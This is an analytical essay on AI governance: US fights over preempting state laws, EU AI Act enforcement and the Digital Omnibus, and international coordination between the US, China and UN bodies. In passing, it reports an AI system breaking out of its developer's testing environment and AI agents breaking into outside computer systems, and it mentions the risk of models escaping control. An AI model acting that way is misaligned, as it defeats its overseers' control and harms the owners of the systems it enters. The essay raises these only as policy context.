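On 19 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so readers couldn't yet check how the bill would determine which of two laws is more protective. That comparison is easy for reporting deadlines but hard for, say, two audits that cover different risks.

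| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on a state law like SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws that regulate AI, for ten years | State could not enforce it |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Mostly displaced |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Displaced if passed later; disputed if already in force |
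| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 summary) | Only less protective laws | Survives where it is stricter |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI (December 2026) | No stronger state laws | Survives where it is stricter |

### Control through national security

While Congress argued about state laws, the administration gained power over frontier models. The June 2026 order asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

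Export controls were written for goods and technology that leave the country, but giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. An online model has foreign users from its first day, and a company can't easily tell all of them from Americans, so an export restriction can take the model off the US market too. After that has happened once, a developer has good reason to treat a request for early access as mandatory, even if it is called voluntary.

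*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois had to pass a law to impose a similar duty.

This route displaces no state law, and developers still have to publish and report under SB 53. But it centralizes the most important decision, whether a company may release a model, and no state has a comparable power. Federal secrecy could limit what states learn, because New York lets developers black out parts of their published documents to comply with federal law.

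LawAI, which supports federal oversight, objects that the older powers were never designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would address much of this. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds by any other means, so the bill would limit the president as well as the states.

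Riker thought that federations form when leaders face a common threat, and the push for preemption on security grounds partly supports that. A year of complaints about a patchwork of state laws persuaded few Democrats to accept preemption. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model was a reason to join Obernolte's effort. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

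But in Riker's account, member states agree to give up some authority in exchange for protection. No US state made such an agreement here, and the federal executive didn't need one because national security was already a federal matter. As alarm about AI grew during 2026, members of Congress also proposed more federal power and less preemption of state law. A threat can apparently strengthen the central government without weakening the states, at least while both are trying to restrain the same companies.

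### What the next Congress will inherit

In early December members of Congress put forward two more bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards. It would also allow the Commerce Department to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

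Neither bill would preempt stronger state laws, nor would the revised FRONTIER Act. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan was still talking to him. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

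Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, which makes a federal ceiling on state laws much less likely than it was in June. Trump has asked for a single national standard and could veto a federal floor that lets California and New York go further, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. If neither side gives way, the states keep their laws.

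### One national rule or many?

The best argument for a single national rule rests on Frazier and Thierer's claim that AI developers can't train one model to two standards. If they are right, one state's training rule affects people across the whole country, so Congress should make the decision because all the affected voters have representatives there.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. Most of the saving disappears if state laws barely slow adoption, which is plausible because most of them put no duties on companies.

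On the other side, LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted too much. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor that lets states go further, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The signatories included consumer groups such as Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the position has some conservative support.

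EPIC, a privacy group, objects that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it is largely right on the law. Supporters of a national rule can accept this and reply that it is a reason for Congress to act. They can also answer LawAI that its complaint was about the June draft, and that the July bill left far more to the states.

Critics can reply to Frazier that the state frontier laws don't regulate training. Frazier's argument would only justify a federal limit on state rules that dictate how developers train their models, and no state has passed such rules. It doesn't justify displacing a duty to report an accident.

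Industry responds that a floor leaves every state free to pass such a rule next year, and that companies have to plan for that possibility. This is a real burden, but Congress could remove it with a narrow ban on state training requirements. A broader ceiling would also stop states from correcting a federal rule that turned out to be too weak, and Congress is likely to get some of the details wrong because the technology changes so quickly.

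## Is the EU AI Act being applied as one law?

The European Union already has the single AI law that the US Congress can't agree on, but national governments employ most of the officials who apply it. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than differing national rules do.

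### Who enforces what

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and a system is a product that uses a model. The European Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities oversee most systems. These authorities can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

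Suppose Google sells a French employer a tool that sorts job applications and runs on Google's own model. The AI Office supervises Google's duties for both the model and the tool, while a French authority supervises the employer. If a French startup had built the tool on Google's model, the French authority would supervise both the startup and the employer.

The AI Board, where every member state has a representative, is supposed to help the 27 national administrations apply the Act consistently. At its tenth meeting, in November 2026, governments compared their experiences of market surveillance and banned practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Board can advise a national authority but can't overrule it.

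### Why one text can apply unevenly

An EU regulation binds companies without any national law, but each country has to appoint its own supervisor to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in both Denmark and Germany have had to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. A German who thinks a company is breaking this rule can complain to the Federal Network Agency, which was given this role by a national law that took effect on 29 July (Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*). Denmark had not yet appointed its supervisor on 6 August, so Danes had the right to complain but no Danish authority to complain to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

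In spring 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had 8 entries, 3 of which still awaited a final national decision. Germany has since passed its law. But CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* describes a much longer list of bodies that governments have notified to the Commission. Both counts can be right if governments notified hundreds of existing inspectorates but were slow to choose one office to coordinate them. Neither list gives staff numbers or budgets, so even a complete list wouldn't show whether the authorities can do the work.

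Countries also organize enforcement differently. Euronews (2025) reported that Germany gave one agency the central role, while Ireland divided the work among about 15 authorities. Each country sets its own penalties within the Act's maximums, so the same breach could cost a company more in one country than in another.

Technical standards should reduce these differences. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but leaves the details to standards bodies. A provider that follows an official EU standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. Without standards, 27 national administrations each have to work out what "accurate" means for a hiring tool. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing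 the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date.

The Commission can sue a government that neglects its duties, but it has become reluctant to. The political scientists R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone found that between 2004 and 2018 the number of infringement cases the Commission opened fell by 67%, and the number it sent to the Court of Justice fell by 87%. They argue that the Commission's leaders needed national governments' support for new laws and didn't want to antagonize them. A government that is slow to set up its AI authority therefore risks less than the treaties suggest.

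### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it moved

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late, according to its preamble.

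| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

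A company that sells hiring software, for example, got another 16 months to comply. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly, which gives companies some reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

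It also moved power to the centre, because the AI Office now has sole authority over systems inside very large platforms and search engines, and over those, such as ChatGPT, that run on a model made by the same company or group. National authorities keep several sensitive areas even where one company made both the model and the system:

- products that already have their own EU safety law
- critical infrastructure
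- the administration of justice
- systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The AI Office must warn the national authority before restricting a system or taking it off that country's market. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the AI Office's fines.

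This is centralization, but national ministers voted for it, and the duties most likely to burden ordinary businesses remain with the member states.

### The Code of Practice and the first enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models depend much less on national governments. Providers have had duties on documentation and copyright since August 2025, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce it. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on these duties and instead points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

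About two dozen companies had signed the code when the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act, so the Commission could still find that one has broken the law. Meta has to show by other means that it complies. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, so the code remains voluntary.

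The Commission alone applies these rules, so companies face one interpretation of them. For instance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and gives a checklist for assigning four kinds of responsibility. If each country read that commitment differently, a developer might need several internal structures.

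The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation under New York's frontier law.

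On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September, so the count may be unreliable.

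After AI agents broke into outside computer systems over the summer, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does have that recall power, but the Act is not yet fully enforced, because the high-risk duties won't apply for at least another year. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents, and it was still gathering information late that month.

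The office also has few people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If Mills's count is right, that's about one person per company. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The omnibus includes a promise of "adequate" resources for the office but no figure, and it leaves the budget to the usual negotiations.

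### What happened with data protection

The EU has already tried to apply a single technology law through national regulators. The GDPR, its privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and the law's "one-stop shop" gives one regulator the lead on a company that operates across borders:

1. The regulator in the country of the company's main EU office investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. Regulators in other affected countries have four weeks to object.
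3. If the lead regulator rejects the objections, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national regulators, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

Companies like this system because they deal mainly with one regulator. But Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU offices in Ireland, so a country with about 1% of the EU's population led the regulation of most of the largest companies. These five also employ thousands of people in Ireland and pay much of its corporation tax, so the Irish government had a lot to lose if it drove them away.

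In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the figure. When it finished a draft decision, the other regulators often thought it too lenient.

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, informing users | €30–50 million | €225 million (2021) | 2 years 9 months |
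| Facebook, personalized advertising | €28–36 million | €210 million (2023) | 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US | None | €1.2 billion (2023) | 2 years 9 months |

Ireland's drafts would have imposed at most €86 million in fines in these three cases, but the final fines totaled €1,635 million. The data transfer case took much longer than the table shows, because the Austrian activist Max Schrems first complained about the transfers in 2013.

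Ireland has issued more in fines than any other country. The law firm DLA Piper counted €3.5 billion by January 2025, about 60% of the EU total. But nearly half of that came from increases that other regulators forced in the three cases above. The Board's binding vote worked well against lenient decisions but couldn't speed up slow ones, because the Board had nothing to vote on until Ireland produced a draft.

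Stricter regulators looked for ways around the lead regulator. France fined Google €150 million in 2022 under a separate law on cookies, which has no one-stop shop. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used an emergency clause in 2023 to ban Meta's personalized advertising on its own territory for three months, and the Board then told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. Ireland also went to court to challenge a Board order to widen its investigations, and lost in January 2025.

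In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. Investigations should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex. The rules will apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

The AI Act avoids the Irish problem for most systems because it gives no special role to the country where a company has its main office, so a lax country can't block a stricter one. If Spain's authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can restrict the system in Spain, wherever the provider is based. If another country's authority objects within three months, the Commission decides whether Spain was right.

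However, the omnibus created something close to a one-stop shop in Brussels for the largest companies' own systems. A national authority that thinks the AI Office is moving too slowly can send a reasoned request and wait four months for an answer, but it cannot impose an emergency ban like Norway's.

### Joint decisions and the EU's endurance

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained in 1988 why such defects are hard to repair. In West Germany, the federal and state governments had to agree on certain joint programmes, such as regional investment aid. Scharpf argued that this produced poor policies that nobody could reform, and he saw the same pattern in European farm subsidies. This "joint-decision trap" arises when a decision needs the consent of all or nearly all the member governments and the old policy continues if they don't agree. Each government that gains from the old policy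 can then block change.

The GDPR fits the second condition because the old procedure would have continued without an agreement. The Commission's 2023 proposal took more than two years to become law, even though almost everyone complained about delays. The AI omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to signature. Governments could pass it by a qualified majority (55% of the countries, with 65% of the population), and if they had failed to agree, the high-risk duties would have applied in August without standards or enough authorities. Governments agree faster when the result of not agreeing is unattractive. This helps when a law needs a quick repair, but it also favours whoever wants to weaken a duty just before it starts.

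In the 2007 chapter *Built to Last?*, Kelemen applied the theory of federal safeguards to the EU and was fairly optimistic that it would endure. National governments can use the Council to resist EU encroachment on their powers, and the Court of Justice can act against both the EU institutions and the member states. European parties are a weak safeguard, because voters mostly choose among national parties. The Court also helps keep the law uniform, since national judges can ask it what an EU rule means, though an answer takes about a year and a half. Kelemen's later work with Pavone suggests the Court is weaker against governments that fail to apply EU law, because it depends largely on the Commission to bring cases against them.

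The EU treaties also contain a rule against needless centralization, called subsidiarity. In matters that the EU shares with its members, it may act only if they can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Fu and Phillips-Robins used much the same principle to decide which AI rules should be federal. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed law, and if the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must reconsider it. This had happened three times by 2016, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals.

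Subsidiarity is a weak limit on AI rules. Models cross borders easily, so the Commission can nearly always argue that 27 separate laws would work worse. National parliaments can also formally object on subsidiarity grounds only to new legislation, not to how the AI Office runs an investigation or to a neighbouring country's lack of inspectors.

### What Brexit showed about leaving

The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020. Before the 2016 referendum, Prime Minister David Cameron used the possibility of leaving to win concessions from the other governments. They agreed to let Britain limit some benefits for new arrivals and to create a procedure through which national parliaments could block proposals. The threat worked as a modest safeguard, but Cameron couldn't withdraw it after calling a vote, and the concessions lapsed when voters chose to leave.

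Britain took three and a half years to negotiate its exit from the EU, and its official forecaster assumes that productivity will be 4% lower in the long run than if it had stayed. No other member has started to leave since. The remaining governments have seen how expensive leaving is, so their threats to leave are probably less credible and EU institutions can ask more of them.

A country that leaves the EU can write its own AI rules, but it loses influence over EU rules that its exporters must still follow. Britain regained that power and has not passed a general AI law, but British companies that sell to customers in the EU must follow the AI Act, and British ministers no longer vote on it. Britain also kept a version of the GDPR, partly because the Commission can end the free flow of personal data from the EU if British data protection weakens too much.

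### Too much power in Brussels, or too little enforcement?

The Commission proposes changes to the AI Act, writes the guidance on it, rules on disputes between national authorities and enforces the duties on models. Since July it alone has enforced the Act for many of the most widely used AI systems. Few bodies in a federation combine so many roles, and people who fear central power can reasonably object. The inspection rules add to the concern, because a national judge can check that an inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary.

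So far, though, there is more evidence for the opposite fear, that weak national enforcement will undermine the Act. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties on AI systems, partly because governments didn't set up their authorities in time. The Commission has few staff to supervise the largest companies, needs help from national police if a company obstructs an inspection, and seldom takes governments to court. National authorities also keep responsibility for the areas where citizens might most fear a distant regulator, such as policing and the courts.

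Weak national enforcement can also lead to central control. If a government can't oversee hiring software by December 2027, companies and campaigners will probably ask the AI Office to do it. The omnibus shows that governments will hand over enforcement powers when they see a practical reason.

More central control wouldn't guarantee more enforcement. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose president has threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he dislikes. If the Commission held back from a case against an American developer to protect a trade deal, no national authority could take over a case about the developer's general-purpose model or chatbot. Under the GDPR, a national regulator unwilling to wait could protect its own residents for three months. A similar emergency power in the AI Act would let governments act when the Commission doesn't, though this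 would create some temporary differences between countries.

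## Can AI rules among countries hold without a centre?

If Ireland and the European Commission disagree about a chatbot, the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. No court can do this for the United States and China unless both agree to accept its ruling. *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), a collection of political science essays edited by Kenneth Oye, argues that governments can often cooperate without a common authority. They are more likely to keep their promises, it argues, if they expect to deal with one another for years, if there are few of them, and if each can see what the others are doing. These conditions are close to those of the repeated game among units.

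### How many governments matter?

Very few of the 193 UN member governments could stop or change a frontier model. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes the same point about AI capabilities. A few other governments matter because companies in their countries supply the hardware. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips.

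If each contribution produces a total benefit of 1.2 times its size, the threshold formula implies that two governments can cooperate when they value next year at least 67% as much as this year. For all 193 governments to cooperate, that figure would have to be at least 83%.

Two rivals may still find cooperation harder than the formula suggests, because it assumes that each cares only about its own results. In that example, full cooperation leaves each government 0.2 ahead. If American officials subtract China's gain from their own, the result is zero, and cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient they are. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. It should matter less for accidents that would hurt both countries, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

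How many governments matter also depends on the rule. Two could agree on rules for training the largest models. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the right hardware, in any country, can run and modify the model, so a rule against misuse needs far more governments to enforce it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is a good argument about who ought to decide, since people everywhere bear the risks, but it doesn't change who is able to break a rule on frontier models.

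### What existing arrangements can make a state do

| Arrangement | What it can make a state do | Who takes part | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, once in force | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Signed in 2024, has not ratified |
| OECD principles | Nothing | OECD members and some other governments | Supports them |
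| G7 reporting framework | Nothing; companies report voluntarily | Mostly large AI companies | Several American developers have reported |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing; the institutes test models together | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Founding member |
| AI summits | Nothing; governments sign declarations | Dozens of governments, including China's | Refused to sign in 2025 |
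| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Opposed the panel's appointment; attended the Dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nothing yet | 38 founding members, led by China | Outside |

The convention is the only one of these that would bind governments in how they regulate AI, and it would do so loosely. It covers public authorities' use of AI but lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The EU, the only party that has ratified the treaty, therefore took on few new duties. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* lists 16 countries and the EU as signatories after one year. The four countries that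 have signed since then, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, have no frontier developers.

Voluntary arrangements can still bring rules closer together. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. Both the AI Act and the convention define an AI system much as the OECD does. Under the G7 framework, companies answer common questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

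Governments launched the network of safety institutes in 2024. The American institute and the network have both since dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but these give no other government a right to see the results.

The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and have hosts through 2028. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) complain that the summits still depend on an ad hoc secretariat and each host's preferred agenda. They want a permanent secretariat and a separate track for frontier AI. The US refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025. By the New Delhi summit in 2026, it was willing to accept voluntary coordination, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*.

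The UN's two AI bodies have only short mandates so far. The Scientific Panel's lasts three years, and the Global Dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The US and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and the US sent a working-level official to the first Dialogue that July.

The panel's first report warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, for fear of politicizing the evidence. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. The co-chairs' caution therefore makes sense, though it leaves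 governments without a proposal to negotiate over.

Before the Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If those rankings reflect governments' real priorities, many governments would place a low value on a common safety rule. In the repeated game, cooperation is harder to sustain when countries value it less.

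China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is aimed at these governments. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as a capacity-building project for the Global South that runs alongside the UN's work and includes no major Western democracy.

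China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of the 38 founding members at the time to approve it, and the organization is not yet fully operational.

Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which experts thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments. The experts also said it had few African members, but Stan (*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026) counts ten African countries among the original 29.

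### Washington and Beijing

If having fewer parties helps, direct talks between the US and China should matter more than any of these bodies. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

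Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

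Three summits in a year, a trade truce and wider negotiations give the US and Chinese governments reasons to protect the relationship. But nobody can tell whether a guardrail has failed if it was never defined. If an AI system picks a target and an officer approves it two seconds later, one government may call that human involvement and the other may not. The US also tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the summit.

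China also takes part in broader talks. Innovation ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies on 2 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The statement promotes innovation and worker training, and governments seldom have much reason to cheat on either.

### Have other countries copied the EU?

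Countries need fewer agreements if they write similar laws anyway. The Brussels effect, through which companies carry EU rules into other markets, could encourage them to do so. Four of the most important laws and bills outside the US and EU differ in how much they borrow from the EU.

Brazil's bill is closest to the AI Act. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 would ban some uses of AI, put heavier duties on high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. The Chamber of Deputies hadn't voted on it by the start of 2026.

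South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk systems, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act's safety duties for the largest models apply from 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws.

Japan went its own way. Its 2025 law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties.

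China started regulating AI before the EU did, so it couldn't have copied the AI Act. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on synthetic media and generative AI followed in 2023. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes their aims as control over information, technological self-sufficiency and content that fits "socialist core values".

A developer can probably satisfy the Korean, Japanese and EU rules with one model, since most of the duties concern documents, labels and risk management. Few Western developers would build China's content rules into a model for everyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so those rules divide the market more than they burden any one product.

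Rules also vary within China. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own AI regulations in 2022, before the national rules on generative AI. Wu draws on the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who describes a "point-to-surface" method of making policy. Local officials try out policies, and national leaders watch the results and decide which should spread. Chinese local governments can therefore experiment without much risk of lasting conflict, but they keep their freedom only as long as Beijing finds it useful. In the United States, nobody in Washington decides which state law the others should copy. Wu thinks the two countries are becoming more alike in one respect, because technology companies increasingly help to regulate AI and exploit differences between local governments.

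### One institution or many?

Some people want one international organization to take charge of AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares this with leaving AI to many overlapping bodies. A central institution has more political weight, and governments with small diplomatic services can follow one negotiation more easily than ten. But a central institution is likely to be slow. The first round of world trade talks, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about seven months, while the Uruguay Round, with 123 countries, took seven and a half years.

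A central body that governments design around today's models could also be poorly suited to the AI of ten years from now, and they would struggle to replace it because some members would benefit from keeping it. Broad membership makes this worse, since the terms have to suit the most reluctant member that the others want to include.

Other scholars are more positive about overlapping institutions. In 2004, Kal Raustiala and David Victor called a set of such institutions with no clear hierarchy a "regime complex". Robert Keohane and Victor argued in 2011 that a regime complex could suit climate policy better than a single treaty, because governments could act on one part of the problem without waiting for agreement on the rest.

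The main drawback is forum-shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stronger patent protection than they could get at the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had more votes. So they moved the issue to the trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. This led to stricter rules, which many poorer countries resented. Forum-shopping therefore doesn't always weaken standards.

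AI governance already works like a regime complex. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed China's WAICO agreement in July. This makes sense for Kazakhstan, which can ask both powers for help. It would become a problem if both powers offered safety rules and countries chose the weaker set. One speaker at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report thought the UN should act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing bodies without creating new frameworks. But that kind of coordination depends on prior agreement about the rules, which the US and China haven't reached.

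Cihon and colleagues concluded that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and six years later it has. Whether governments should now try for a more centralized system depends partly on how earlier international bodies got countries to comply.

### Aviation: losing access to foreign airports

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for planes, pilots and airports but relies on its members to enforce them, because it can't ground an airline or fine a country. Under the 1944 treaty that created it, countries accept one another's licences for planes and crews as long as these meet the minimum standards. A country that falls short can lose access to other countries' airports.

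ICAO has made compliance visible by auditing its members' aviation regulators since 1999. In 2015 it announced a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US barred them from starting new routes there. Thailand rebuilt its regulator, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

The system works less well against deliberate political breaches. In 2021, Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight land, and arrested an opposition journalist on board. ICAO's members condemned this a year later, but the main penalty came from the EU, which had already closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines.

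### Ozone: cheating that shows up in the air

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Conditions were favourable because a few companies made most of these chemicals and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out by forbidding members to trade the chemicals with outsiders. Rich members pay into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs.

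The protocol avoids some of the slowness that Cihon and colleagues worry about. Members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the vote binds all of them without new ratifications.

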